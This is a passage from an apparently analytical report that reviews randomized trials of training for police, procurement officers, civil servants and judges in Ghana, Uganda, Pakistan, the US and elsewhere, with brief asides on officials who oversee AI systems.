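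One of the three explanations Harris and colleagues offer is that the lessons needed reinforcement. The extra cases coincided with the months when the WhatsApp groups were most active, and cases rose again in February and March 2020, after the ceremony in December. That gap makes the timing only a loose fit, and the researchers did not collect data from the WhatsApp groups. The phishing trials also suggested that reminders help but wear off quickly. But forgetting cannot fully explain the results in Ghana, because officers who had forgotten the course should also have gone back to cheating in the coin game.

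Resistance from colleagues and superiors explains that difference better. An officer plays the game alone, on the phone, with nobody to please or annoy. On the road, the officer spends a week or two at one post with one to three colleagues, some of them probably untrained, and answers to superiors on whom the course had no clear effect. An exercise on the first day described this problem: an officer stops a car that may be carrying drugs, the influential driver telephones the officer's supervisor, and the supervisor says to let the driver go. The groups had to decide which value mattered most. A course can help constables make that decision but cannot protect them if they then disobey the supervisor.

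The evidence for resistance comes from promotions. In the control districts, every low-ranking officer in the survey was promoted between the two interviews, which were about two years apart. In the trained districts, low-ranking officers were 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted. The researchers take this as a sign that the hierarchy discouraged honest policing, or at least did not reward it. If about a third of the officers surveyed in the trained districts were of low rank, the gap amounts to some eleven people. Nobody recorded why they missed promotion, and the comparison includes low-ranking officers who never took the course. The missed promotions are also unlikely to have caused the fall in cases directly, because most of the two years came after it, but the same pressure may explain both.

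Two other studies give the social explanation some support. Harris and colleagues report that in Ukraine, integrity training made law students less willing to help with bribes only when they knew that most of their peers had taken it too. In Mexico City, Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025) tested training in fair treatment of citizens in a randomized trial of 1,854 police officers, described in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*. Canales credits the training with better behaviour "when backed by leadership", according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Finds Leadership-backed Training Key to Better Policing*. However, trained officers in Ghana did about equally well regardless of how many of their colleagues had attended.

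The remaining explanation is more hopeful but, as the researchers concede, unlikely. Drivers across the region may have noticed the stricter policing and started to break fewer rules or offer fewer bribes, leaving officers everywhere with less to do. But even at the peak, an officer in a trained district filed about one case every two months, which few drivers would have noticed.

Resistance from superiors and a lack of reinforcement are both still plausible explanations, and they call for different remedies. Refresher sessions would address a lack of reinforcement. Addressing resistance would mean starting with the commanders and changing what happens to a constable who refuses an order to look away. A further trial could distinguish between the two explanations by sending reminders to some trained districts and training the commanders in others.

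### Trials in Bangladesh and Nepal

The ten-country survey led several governments to ask how to design better ethics courses. Meyer-Sahling's team responded with the trials in Bangladesh and Nepal, in which a lottery decided who took the course first. In Bangladesh, the team taught a one-day course on "ethical leadership" to 1,404 police officers in the district of Comilla. In Nepal, the participants were tax officials from 40 offices.

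The Bangladeshi researchers' first survey, in June 2021, also used a cheating test. Officers had ten seconds to find the missing number in each of five puzzles and earned 50 taka for each one they said they had solved, but only one puzzle had a solution. On average, officers claimed to have solved 2.2 of the four impossible puzzles, and more than 80 per cent claimed at least one.

The team surveyed the officers again in December 2021. According to slides that GI-ACE published in February 2022, while the researchers were still cleaning the data, trained officers were more willing to turn down gifts. But when the researchers asked officers about excuses for unethical behaviour, only 39 per cent gave the same answer in December as in June, according to the same slides. When answers change that much, simply comparing them before and after a course would be nearly useless for judging the course,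 and even a trial with a control group needs many people to detect a small effect.

GI-ACE later reported that unethical behaviour had decreased among trained officers in Bangladesh, and that participants in both countries had become more competent and confident in handling ethical problems. It gave no figures, and it lists no paper on either trial among the project's publications. The University of Nottingham's *Anti-Corruption, Ethics and Integrity Management in the Global South*, a page on Meyer-Sahling's research, describes the results as "robust evidence" that ethics training improves behaviour, also without figures. The Bangladesh police are extending the course beyond Comilla and plan to offer it across the country.

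Until the team publishes the size of these effects, the two trials add little to the evidence from Ghana. They may also be unable to show how long the effects last, which is one of the questions GI-ACE set for them. The control group was due to be trained after the second survey, so in Bangladesh the researchers could compare trained with untrained officers for six months at most. In Ghana, the extra traffic cases disappeared within about that time, but the researchers could see this because the control districts were still untrained.

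## Training procurement officers in Uganda to publish contracts

The traffic police in Ghana already knew that taking bribes is wrong, but they had difficulty acting on that knowledge among colleagues and superiors who might not support them. Other officials neglect a duty because nobody has shown them how to carry it out. A course has a better chance of fixing this lack of skill than a lack of motivation. Researchers in Uganda tried to tell the two problems apart among district officials who must publish what their district buys.

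### The duty to publish

Uganda's districts handle about a tenth of public spending, including money for schools, local roads, clinics and water. Since 2015 the country has had a Government Procurement Portal, a website on which district procurement officers must post information at four stages:

1. **Plan.** The officer lists what the district expects to buy that year, with estimated costs.
2. **Tender.** When the district is ready to collect bids, the officer posts a notice so that any firm can compete.
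3. **Best bid.** The officer publishes the winning bid, its value and the criteria used to judge it.
4. **Award.** After the district signs the contract, the officer posts a notice of the award.

Only 42 of 134 districts uploaded their plans as required in the financial year that began in 2021, and compliance was considerably lower at the later stages, according to *Training for Bureaucrats Improves Transparency in Public Procurement among Ugandan District Governments* (Buntaine, Babago and colleagues, 2023).

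The work is mostly filling in forms. Masagazi's *The Government Procurement Portal*, a set of training slides from Uganda's procurement regulator, shows officers how to log in, create a yearly plan and complete a form for each item. Officers who get stuck on the plan cannot post a tender, because the plan must be on the portal first.

Only 53 of Uganda's 136 districts had registered on the government procurement portal (GPP) by July 2020, according to *More districts embrace open contracting in Uganda* (2020), a notice from the Africa Freedom of Information Centre (AFIC), a campaign group. After a training session that AFIC ran with the regulator, the procurement officer of Yumbe district said, "I had never used GPP before".

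Officials may leave a page empty for reasons other than lack of skill. Published bids and prices can expose a corrupt deal, so an official who profits from one has good reason not to post them. Procurement officers are also busy, and many file the same information on paper and in other systems.

### Half a day of training and a weekly message

Buntaine and colleagues worked with the regulator and with Transparency International Uganda, an anti-corruption organisation. They invited procurement officers from 50 districts to a half-day session, in person or online, and paid them a small daily allowance. The session covered every part of the portal. Attendance was voluntary, though the law made posting on the portal compulsory. Afterwards, Transparency International's staff sent the officers weekly reminders and helped them with technical problems. The project did not contact the other 84 districts.

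The researchers then used a lottery to choose 25 of the 50 districts, balanced by region. They told officers in those districts that they could win an award at a national ceremony. Prizes would go to the most improved districts as well as the best, so that districts starting from a low level also had a reason to try. The two halves had separate WhatsApp groups to keep news of the award from spreading. Boona FM, a Ugandan broadcaster, reported that Ibanda district came first, Kabale second and Mbarara third.

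### What the trained districts posted

The regulator gave the researchers the date of every upload, so they could count what each district posted in the year after the training. The table shows how much more the trained districts posted than the untrained ones, adjusted for how much each district had posted before.

| | Extra items per district | Extra value per district (Ugandan shillings) |
|---|---|---|
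| Training only (25 districts) | 87 | 5.0 billion |
| Training and chance of an award (25 districts) | 87 | 5.6 billion |

Five billion shillings is about $1.4 million. The plausible range for training alone is about 29 to 144 extra items, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Still, if a district posted every purchase at all four stages, 87 items would cover only about 22 purchases. The gains were also uneven. If only 42 districts nationwide uploaded their plans as required that year, at least eight of the 50 trained districts did not.

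Buntaine and colleagues also estimate that trained districts published 10 to 18 times as much as untrained districts, by number and by value. This is the most striking figure in the study and the least reliable. Their main table, read in the usual way, implies larger multiples, from about 28 to 90 for the number of items, while in the abstract they write only "several times".

Multiples are unstable here because many districts had posted nothing. An increase from zero can't be expressed as a multiple, so the researchers added 0.1 to every count before calculating. A district that goes from 0 to 10 items then appears to have risen 101-fold (from 0.1 to 10.1). Adding 1 instead would make it 11-fold. The district posted 10 more items either way, so the number of extra items is a better guide.

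The chance of an award made little or no detectable difference. In a direct comparison of the two halves of the trained group, it added about 35 items per district, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 82 more. The comparison in the table, which uses different adjustments, shows a gain of less than one item. With 25 districts on each side and very uneven posting, the trial was too imprecise to show whether the award had no effect or nearly doubled the effect of training.

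### How the 50 districts were chosen

A lottery decided who heard about the award, so the comparison between the two halves is fair, though imprecise. Transparency International chose districts for the training without a lottery, mostly picking ones where it already knew officials and adding some it wanted to work with in future. The researchers chose this method because they had to do much of the recruitment by phone during Covid-19 lockdowns.

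The trained districts were already posting more contracts than the others before the programme began. Buntaine and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too low, because those districts had less room to improve. But posting was low almost everywhere, so the trained districts still had plenty of room. Their early lead could just as well mean that they had keener officers or more supportive bosses, and would have pulled further ahead without the training.

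The adjustment for earlier posting solves only part of this problem. Suppose two districts each posted five items in the year before the training. In one, the head of the administration knows Transparency International's staff and wants the district to look open, while in the other, nobody has heard of the organization. The adjustment treats these districts as identical, although the first was probably more likely to improve without the training.

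Selection probably doesn't explain the entire gap, which is large and opened up in many districts at once. But the trained districts already differed from the others, so the figure of 10 to 18 times can't be attributed to training alone. Earlier evidence from Uganda has a similar weakness. The Basel Institute on Governance reports that the education ministry's disclosure rate rose from 33 per cent in 2017 to 83 per cent in 2018 after training sessions, but gives no figures for comparable agencies that weren't trained.

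### Missing skill or missing motivation

Buntaine and colleagues conclude that officers lacked skill, not motivation. Their best argument is that the course did not change officers' pay, careers or risk of getting caught. If officers had been leaving the portal empty to hide corrupt deals, half a day of instruction should have made little difference.

Comparing the two explanations properly would have required four randomly assigned groups: training only, award only, both and neither. The study had no award-only group. The award was also only one kind of incentive, and perhaps a weak one. In *The limits of awards for anti-corruption* (Buntaine, Bagabo and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers offered public recognition to elected village committee members who oversaw projects near a Ugandan national park. It did not improve how they managed the projects. Some members felt that corruption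 higher up put the results beyond their control, and many said that money would have motivated them. The failure of an award is therefore weak evidence on whether officials lack motivation.

The training may itself have motivated officers. An officer who gets a weekly message from an anti-corruption organisation knows that someone is watching the portal, even if the message contains no useful advice.

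Attention alone got Uganda's health agencies to publish many more contracts. In early 2020, AFIC showed them a draft report that criticised how little they published. The top official at the health ministry told her staff to start publishing, and they replied that they did not know how. AFIC and the regulator trained officers from the ministry and five other bodies on 16 March. But according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Improving disclosure and value for money in health procurement in Uganda*, the number of contracts these agencies published had already risen from 40 in January to more than 400 in February.

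Some of that jump may have come from clearing a backlog, and the lockdown that followed makes it hard to tell what the training added. Even so, the tenfold increase before the course is as large as the lower end of the effect that Buntaine and colleagues attribute to their own training. Some people in those agencies evidently knew how to use the portal and needed someone in authority to insist that they use it.

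### What more publishing achieves

Publishing contracts is meant to get the public better value and reduce corruption, but the study measured neither. Buntaine and colleagues counted uploads and added up their value. They did not compare prices, count the firms that bid or check whether the posted figures were accurate. Research elsewhere has linked buyers' competence to the results of their contracts, but this study does not show that the trained districts made better purchases.

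Publishing contracts lets outsiders check prices. AFIC examined the health contracts on the portal from 2016 to 2019 and found that nearly half were priced above the market. But it could check only the contracts agencies had posted, which made up less than 1 per cent of the expected value of health purchases.

Firms may not respond to published tenders, though. In a field experiment in Uganda, Colonnelli, Loiacono and colleagues found that giving firms more information about tenders did not by itself lead more of them to take part (*Do Information Frictions and Corruption Perceptions Kill Competition?*). Firms bid more often and won more contracts when the researchers changed the firms' view of how honest the public bodies were.

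The portal also omits much of what an overseer would want to know. Muhoozi reported in *Why govt is moving to upgrade procurement portal* (November 2025) that it published only 26 of the 148 items in an international standard for infrastructure data, and very little on whether builders finish on time and to specification. Even if a district posted everything the portal allows, residents might still be unable to find out whether a road was built properly.

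### Why this course may have worked better than most

Despite these doubts, the trained districts did far more of what the course taught, a result the yearly security course in San Diego did not achieve. Several features of the Ugandan training probably helped.

The officers had one task to learn, and many could not already do it. Unlike the Swiss employees, who already knew the phishing advice, a procurement officer who has never logged in to the portal needs to learn how to use it, and half a day is long enough to teach that.

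Help also continued after the session. An officer who forgot how to enter a bid could ask Transparency International's staff while filling in the form. Each new purchase also gave officers a chance to use the skill, whereas an employee has to notice a phishing email among hundreds of ordinary ones.

Finally, anyone, including the regulator, a journalist or a losing bidder, could check the website to see whether a district had posted its contracts. Few other courses lead to work that is so easy to check; for example, nobody outside the police could tell whether a Ghanaian constable had turned down a bribe.

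Some tasks in overseeing an AI system are similar to publishing contracts, such as recording each time an official overrules the system or running the agency's own test data through it on schedule. Training of this kind could help with those tasks, but it is much less certain to teach judgement. An official deciding whether a vendor's accuracy claim is sound has no form to fill in. Outsiders can check whether a contract notice is on the portal, but they may not find out for years whether the official's decision was right.

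### Staff turnover and a new system

Public bodies can also lose the skill when the person who learned it leaves. Uganda Online's *Uganda's Public Procurement Portal Sees Sharp Drop in Infrastructure Data Reporting* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report, states that public bodies disclosed 126 infrastructure projects on the portal in 2022, after a round of staff training, and 253 in 2024, but only 6 in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026.

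These figures cover one type of spending across the whole country, so they don't show what happened in the 50 districts. A representative of CoST Uganda, which campaigns for openness in infrastructure, blamed staff turnover, too little refresher training, weak enforcement, poor internet access and problems connecting different systems. In Ghana, by contrast, most of the trained officers were still in their jobs when their extra cases disappeared. A Ugandan district that loses its one trained officer may be unable to publish contracts.

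The government is now replacing much of the process that the officers had to learn. *Accounting officers trained as Uganda expands electronic procurement system* (Kasoma, 2026) reports that 36 public bodies already use a system that handles purchases online, from advertising to signing the contract, and another 100 are joining. In August 2026 the government began with three days of training for the heads of these bodies, who are legally responsible for what the bodies buy. It plans to train procurement officers too, and is assigning a technical officer to each body. Officers will have to make purchases through the new system, so they will have less opportunity to leave their records off it.

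## Teaching senior officials in Pakistan to weigh evidence

Overseers have to judge other people's claims as well as follow procedures, such as posting contracts on Uganda's portal. Researchers in Pakistan tested whether a compulsory course could improve this judgement.

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, ran a randomized trial at the academy that trains Pakistan's elite civil servants. About 15,000 people sit the entrance exam each year, and about 200 get in. The paper calls the trainees deputy ministers, and their future jobs include advising the cabinet, but they averaged about 27 years old and had just entered service.

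### A lottery between two books

In October 2020 the researchers offered the officials a choice of two books. One was *Mastering 'Metrics*, by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, an introduction to econometrics, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. It explains why randomized trials give reliable answers and what researchers can do when they cannot run one. The other was *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as the placebo.

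Choosing a book improved an official's odds of getting it but did not guarantee it. Officials who chose econometrics had a 60 per cent chance of getting that book, and those who chose self-help had an 85 per cent chance of getting theirs. If 100 officials had chosen each book, the lottery would have given the econometrics book to 60 who chose it and 15 who did not. Of these 75 readers, 80 per cent would have wanted the book, compared with 32 per cent of the other 125 officials. Because the readers would have been keener on econometrics from the start, the researchers adjusted for each official's choice.

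### Essays that counted towards a career

The academy's director then emailed everyone a compulsory assignment. Each official had a month to write two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarizing the book chapter by chapter and the other explaining how its lessons applied to the official's job. The workshop made up 5 per cent of the academy's graduation requirements, and results at the academy affect where an official is posted.

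In March 2021 the two groups met separately online. In each group, the three officials with the best essays each won a commemorative shield and a shopping voucher worth $80 to $150, and presented their ideas to their colleagues. Each group then watched a half-hour video lecture by an author of its book and discussed how to use it at work. About 90 per cent of the officials took part.

The officials had to summarize a book chapter by chapter, which required reading at least some of it, whereas staff at San Diego could close a phishing lesson within seconds. But the self-help group also had essays, prizes and grades, so the trial measures what the econometrics added when both groups had the same reasons to work hard, and does not show that those reasons made the difference.

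### Attitudes and exam results

By the March meeting, officials with the econometrics book rated the importance of quantitative analysis 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale than the self-help group, which averaged 2.7. After the lecture and discussion, the gap was 1.5 points. Trained officials were also 22 percentage points more likely to say they would run a randomized trial to find out whether a programme works. Their opinion of qualitative evidence did not change.

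Answers like these may only show that the officials had noticed what they were expected to say. The exams are better evidence, because the academy set them as part of its normal programme. Some months after the training, the econometrics group scored about 0.5 SD higher in public policy and 0.8 SD higher in research methods, with no difference in teamwork. A gain of 0.8 SD would move an official from the middle of the group to above about 79 of every 100 colleagues. But the research methods course covered statistics and randomized trials, so anyone who had read the econometrics book had already seen some of the material. The gain in public policy, where officials analysed past government decisions, is more impressive.

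A mandate also reaches people who don't want the course, so it matters whether reluctant officials benefited. Random assignment to the econometrics book raised the research methods score by about 0.5 SD among officials who had asked for the self-help book and by about 1 SD among those who had asked for econometrics. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the training worked equally well for both groups, since chance could explain the gap. But only 15 per cent of the officials who preferred self-help were assigned the econometrics book, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The results do suggest that reluctant officials learned something.

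### The deworming decision

In May 2021, about six months after the lottery, the officials made a mock policy decision. They had to imagine running Kuchlak, a poor town in Balochistan, with enough money for only one of two projects that cost about the same. One project would treat schoolchildren for intestinal worms and the other would put a computer lab in every school. Officials of similar rank were actually facing this choice at the time.

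1. Each official guessed how much deworming raises children's hourly earnings 20 years later. The average guess was about 5 per cent in both groups.
2. The researchers recommended the computer labs, "given IT is the future". They did this so that an official who wanted to please them would choose the labs.
3. Each official stated how much they would pay, from their own pocket and from public funds, for a senior bureaucrat's advice, a randomized trial, and last year's local data on schools with and without each project.
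4. The official chose a project.
5. The researchers showed the official a summary of a long-running randomized trial, in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13 per cent. They also recommended the computer labs again.
6. The official answered all the questions a second time.

Among trained officials, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The increase came from those who had guessed an effect below 13 per cent, which makes sense, since the trial gave the others no new reason to favour deworming. The self-help group hardly reacted, and a few of its members moved their guesses away from the trial's result.

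Before they saw the summary, trained officials were willing to spend about 980,000 rupees of public money (about $6,300) on a randomized trial, compared with 225,000 in the self-help group. They were willing to spend about half as much as the self-help group on the local data, and about the same on a bureaucrat's advice.

The local data show why the course might have had this effect. Pupils at schools with computer labs had 15 per cent higher incomes, while those at schools with deworming had only 5 per cent higher, so the labs looked more effective. But schools that can afford computers probably have richer pupils, who would have earned more anyway. The book teaches readers to distrust such comparisons.

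### Reasons for caution

The decision was staged, and no money changed hands. The amounts officials said they would pay are especially hard to interpret, because the question about the local data told them what the data showed. After reading the summary, trained officials still offered far more public money for a trial than the others did, but a stricter test found that chance could produce a gap that large about 15 per cent of the time.

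The recommendation to choose computer labs makes it somewhat less likely that officials were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the recommendation was a single sentence, while the training included two graded essays, a lecture and a discussion about a book that presents randomized trials as the ideal. One of the researchers, Naseer, had run the workshop and received copies of the essays, so officials could probably tell which answer she would approve of.

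A bigger problem is that the researchers showed the officials a trial of deworming but none of computer labs. A careful official would also have asked how many children in Kuchlak have worms. The summary credited deworming with "up to 3 additional years of schooling", an enormous effect for a few pills. The figure was apparently a mistake for the two or three extra years of deworming that children in the original study received.

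An official who accepted this summary without question would have made the same choice as one who weighed it carefully. So the course may have taught officials to judge evidence, or only to trust the word "randomized". The difference matters for an overseer because a vendor can run a randomized trial on cases chosen to suit its product.

The effects are also unusually large for a short course, and they come from 190 of the 213 officials in a single year's intake. Mehmood and colleagues say that other researchers need to repeat the trial before anyone assumes similar effects elsewhere. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* calls the study "fascinating" and praises the range of behaviour it measured. It also mistakenly describes the participants, who were new recruits, as well into their careers. Officials with 20 years of settled habits might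 respond less.

Officials may not always need training to act on evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors in which simply telling them about research results led them to change policies.

### Real budgets and tax collection

Later versions of the Pakistani study report on officials' actual work as well as the mock decision. Mehmood (2022) reports in a conference abstract that, one year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely to choose policies backed by a randomized trial in their official duties, and they tripled the funding for them. These figures come from the officials' budget recommendations, according to slides by Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023). Training had no effect on recommendations for policies on which the researchers had shown no trial evidence.

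This is much closer to transfer than a mock decision or an exam. But it still concerns deworming, the policy the officials had read about in May, so it doesn't show that they looked for good evidence on anything else. The researchers listed deworming as a hypothesis in the trial registry (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022) only in December 2022, six months after the conference for which they had submitted the result. That was too late for the registration to protect against picking out the best result afterwards.

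The team's second trial, of 230 tax officers, could be more informative. Half the officers were trained in econometrics. All received a one-page summary of research showing that reminder letters increase tax collection. Half the summaries described a randomized trial, and the rest described a study that only found a correlation. If the course teaches people to weigh evidence, trained officers should respond more to the randomized trial than to the correlation. The researchers also planned to record the number of letters each officer sent and the tax each district collected, to measure both behaviour and results.

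In January 2023 the researchers had collected the data but not analysed them, and the registry entry lists no results. A study in Ghana is a reason not to assume that the Pakistani course raised tax revenue. In *Tax Knowledge in Equilibrium*, Jensen, Kumar and Poensgen (2026) tested a programme that taught property owners and officials about property tax. People knew more afterwards but did not pay more tax, perhaps partly because owners had learned legal ways to reduce their bills. The content was different from that of the Pakistani course, but the programme shows how learning can fail to produce the result a government wants.

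### A test straight after an online course

The Inter-American Development Bank, which works with governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, offers officials a free online course in behavioural economics, the study of how real decisions depart from strict calculation. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), a working paper from the bank, reports a trial that randomly assigned participants to take a seven-question test before or after the course. Those who took it afterwards scored 0.87 SD higher, slightly more than the best exam result in Pakistan.

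Rojas and Scartascini (2025), in *Debiasing policymakers. The role of behavioral economics training*, used the same design with the Spanish version of the course, which takes four to five hours a week for about four weeks. Of the 25,189 people who registered, only 5,664 finished. The researchers compared finishers who took the test before the course with those who took it afterwards, so finishers' motivation alone does not explain the result. Those tested afterwards scored 0.6 SD higher, or about one more correct answer out of five.

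The gain depended heavily on the question. One question asked which message would best persuade parents to give their children micronutrients against anaemia. The answer marked correct was the message that used two ideas from the course, that people copy their neighbours and that they fear losses. About 24 per cent of the people tested before the course chose it, compared with 58 per cent of those tested after it. The researchers did not check whether this message would persuade more parents.

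Another question, which had a mathematical answer, offered a choice between two programmes for a disease that threatens 600 people. Under the first, 300 people will certainly die. The second has a 40 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 60 per cent chance of saving no one, so on average 360 people will die. A little over half of each group chose the first programme, which is the better one, but the share was slightly lower among people who had finished the course. The course was much better at teaching its own ideas than at improving calculation.

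A test taken straight after a course measures learning, but it can't show whether people will remember the lesson in six months or use it at work. Rojas and Scartascini acknowledge that they did not measure how long the gains lasted. Such a test is most useful when people do badly on it, because those who cannot answer the questions on the last day are unlikely to apply the lesson a year later. The trial is also weak evidence about compulsory training, since everyone had volunteered and more than three-quarters dropped out.

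### American judges who studied economics

A course for judges in the United States provides stronger evidence that training can alter real decisions, and a reason to be cautious about that influence. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught judges economics for two weeks at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, a leading advocate of free markets, and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. Attendance was voluntary, but by 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had taken the course.

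Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared how judges' decisions changed after the course with the decisions of judges who attended in other years. The organizers gave out places first come, first served rather than by lottery, but the course was often full, so the year a judge attended still depended partly on luck. Courts also generally assign cases to judges at random, so trained judges did not simply get different kinds of cases.

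After the course, appeal judges were 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and their sentences were about 20 per cent longer. The agency result is less certain than the sentencing result because, in some versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting before they attended. Ash and colleagues cannot rule out that some judges signed up because their views were changing.

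The increase in votes against agencies fits the course, since the economists who founded this approach to law criticized regulation for its hidden costs. The harsher sentences are harder to explain. The same economists argued that severe punishment deters crime, but the course did not emphasize criminal law, and judges could equally have concluded that prison costs too much. The lectures may still have influenced sentencing, because Friedman used his to argue for legalizing drugs, and the increase in imprisonment was smaller for drug crimes, too small to distinguish from chance. The judges used more economic language in their opinions but no more statistical language, although the programme included some statistics, so they seem to have learned the lecturers' way of thinking about policy more than their methods for testing it.

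An earlier study found that parties were less likely to appeal against trained judges' antitrust decisions, which may mean that the decisions were sounder. However, other judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions any more often. Ash and colleagues leave open whether the judges became better at their job, because the answer depends on whether one thinks this school of economics is right about regulation and punishment. A course about the harm done by pollution or long prison sentences might have changed the same judges in the opposite direction.

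In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned elite Pakistani officials to workshops on AI, which made them more willing to adopt it and to fund digital projects. The researchers also randomly exposed some officials to activism about the fairness of AI, which made them less willing to do either. Either message could lead an official to a better or worse decision, depending on the system.

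### Telling better decisions from changed ones

In the phishing trials the right action was always clear, and in Uganda researchers could check whether a contract was on the website. To assess judgement calls, researchers need a standard of correctness that does not come from the course. They also need to include cases where following the course's lesson would lead to the wrong decision.

Suppose a ministry tests its purchasing officers on 20 bids for AI systems, which outside experts have written so that 10 are sound and 10 are flawed. Untrained officers reject 4 of the flawed bids and 2 of the sound ones, so they judge 12 of the 20 correctly. The ministry then tries two courses, each with a different group of officers.

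| | Flawed bids rejected (of 10) | Sound bids rejected (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Course A | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Course B | 8 | 2 | 16 |

Course A has only made officers more suspicious. They catch more bad systems, but they now reject good ones as often as they used to miss bad ones, and their total score is no higher. Course B has taught officers to tell good systems from bad ones. Researchers could score any training in judgement this way, including courses in which police officers practise difficult decisions. If the ministry had tested its officers only on flawed bids, the two courses would have looked equally good, because both doubled the number of flawed bids that officers rejected. The deworming exercise had a similar limitation. It included a weak comparison but no flawed randomized trial, so officials who trusted every trial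 would have done as well as those who could judge one.

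## Bias classes and decision practice for police in New York and Chicago

The officials in Pakistan had a month to write their essays about evidence, but a police officer may have only seconds to decide whether a man is holding a gun or a phone. The New York and Chicago police introduced compulsory training meant to improve such judgements, and researchers followed what officers did afterwards. New York gave each officer a one-day class on unconscious bias, while Chicago had officers practise finding more than one explanation for what they saw.

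### A day on unconscious bias

Implicit bias is the influence of stereotypes on people who are unaware of it and may sincerely reject those stereotypes. It is strongest when people must decide quickly with incomplete information, as police often do. The theory behind bias training is that officers who know about this influence, and want to be fair, can learn to correct for it. If so, training should reduce how often officers stop, arrest and use force on Black and Hispanic people relative to white people.

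Bias training spread quickly. *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) cites a CBS News survey in which 105 of 109 police departments taught the subject and 93 made it compulsory. New York began its training in February 2018 and covered all of its 36,000 officers. In 2013, a federal court had ruled that the city's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional, partly because they discriminated by race. The court ordered many reforms but not bias training, which the department added on its own. WCLK (2020), a US radio station, described the training as mandatory.

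The course, Fair and Impartial Policing, took eight hours. The instructors, nearly all of them current or former police, took care not to accuse anyone. They described experiments on bias and argued that biased policing also puts officers in danger, because an officer who suspects the wrong people will overlook real threats. They taught officers to slow down where possible, to be wary of callers who report somebody as suspicious, and to ask themselves, "Would I still be stopping this person if they were White?" The day also included a little practice, in which small groups acted out encounters with the public.

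### What New York's officers learned

Worden and colleagues surveyed officers before the class on even-numbered dates and after it on odd-numbered dates, so the two groups were close to randomly assigned. About 7,500 officers answered. Before the class, 33 per cent agreed that stereotypes could unconsciously affect how they treated people, compared with 55 per cent after it. The share who agreed that biased policing can make police unsafe rose from 58 to 69 per cent.

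These gains are real but modest, given that officers took the survey minutes after the lesson. If the survey had been an exam, little more than half would have passed. Officers nevertheless liked the course, and 70 per cent said they understood implicit bias better.

Officers had forgotten some of what they learned by the time of a second survey, 2 to 13 months after the training. In that survey, 42 per cent said they had not tried to apply the training in the previous month, 31 per cent said they had done so sometimes and 27 per cent frequently. Those who answered seem to have cared less about discrimination than their colleagues, so the whole force may have used the techniques more. But some of the reported use may not be due to the training, since an officer who reports "slowing down" may have done so for years.

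### Stops, arrests and force in New York

To see whether any of this affected policing on the street, the researchers varied when officers were trained. They sorted police commands, such as precincts, into five pairs of groups and randomly chose which group in each pair to train first, much as in the ethics trials in Nepal and Bangladesh. *Implicit Bias Training for Police*, the later journal article on the trial, covers 14,471 officers and police records from April 2018 to May 2019. The researchers estimated how likely each stop, frisk, search, arrest, summons or use of force was to involve a Black or Hispanic person rather than a white one.

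Neither the 2020 report nor the journal article found a reliable change. A few of the many estimates in the 2020 report were statistically significant, but only two of those pointed to an intended effect, and a few significant results would be expected by chance from that many tests. In the journal article, Worden and colleagues report no significant estimates, even among officers more motivated to act without prejudice.

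This doesn't prove that the course had no effect. Some estimates were very imprecise. In one subgroup of officers, the odds that a summons went to a Black person rather than a white one fell by 25 per cent after training, with a plausible range from a 46 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. Policing also changed during the trial. Many officers received body cameras, senior officers began to face regular reviews of whether their officers were reporting stops, and the department told officers to issue a summons instead of making an arrest in most cases of public marijuana smoking. About nine in ten people arrested for marijuana had been Black or Hispanic, so that instruction alone could have changed the figures more than any class.

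Worden and colleagues also question the theory, since nobody had shown that implicit bias causes the disparities in police records. In one laboratory experiment, officers were quicker to "shoot" armed Black figures than armed white ones, which suggests bias. But unlike members of the public, they were no more likely to shoot an unarmed Black figure by mistake than an unarmed white one. If disparities come mostly from poverty, housing or department practices, even a perfect course on bias would barely reduce them.

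The researchers think it more plausible that officers had too little practice to become good at the techniques than that they failed to use them. Neither the department nor the training company had named changing behaviour as a goal of the course.

### Practising a second explanation in Chicago

*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah 2023, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) starts from a different theory. It argues that stress, time pressure and too much information push officers to settle on the first explanation that comes to mind, even if the officers are well-meaning and the rules are good. For example, a teenager throws a bottle into the street and runs when an officer shouts. The officer assumes the teenager is guilty of something worse, gives chase and makes an arrest for obstruction, though the teenager may simply have been frightened.

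Their course, Situational Decision-making, consisted of four sessions of four hours, usually several weeks apart, so that officers could try out the lessons on duty and discuss them at the next session. Each class had about 16 officers and four trainers. It worked on several habits:

- **Staying calm.** Officers did breathing exercises, some of them while listening to recordings of chaotic radio calls.
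- **Spotting "thinking traps".** These include assuming the worst, taking an insult personally and looking only for evidence that fits a hunch.
- **Separating facts from impressions.** Officers described a scene as a camera would record it. A camera can show a man refusing to produce his ID, but it can't show disrespect.
- **Finding other explanations.** Officers watched ambiguous videos, wrote down their own interpretations and then debated them.

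One video shows a young woman pacing barefoot in the snow. A man tells the officer that she is his girlfriend's sister and takes her back inside. In the case that inspired the video, the woman had been kidnapped. Looking for a second explanation can therefore make an officer either more or less suspicious.

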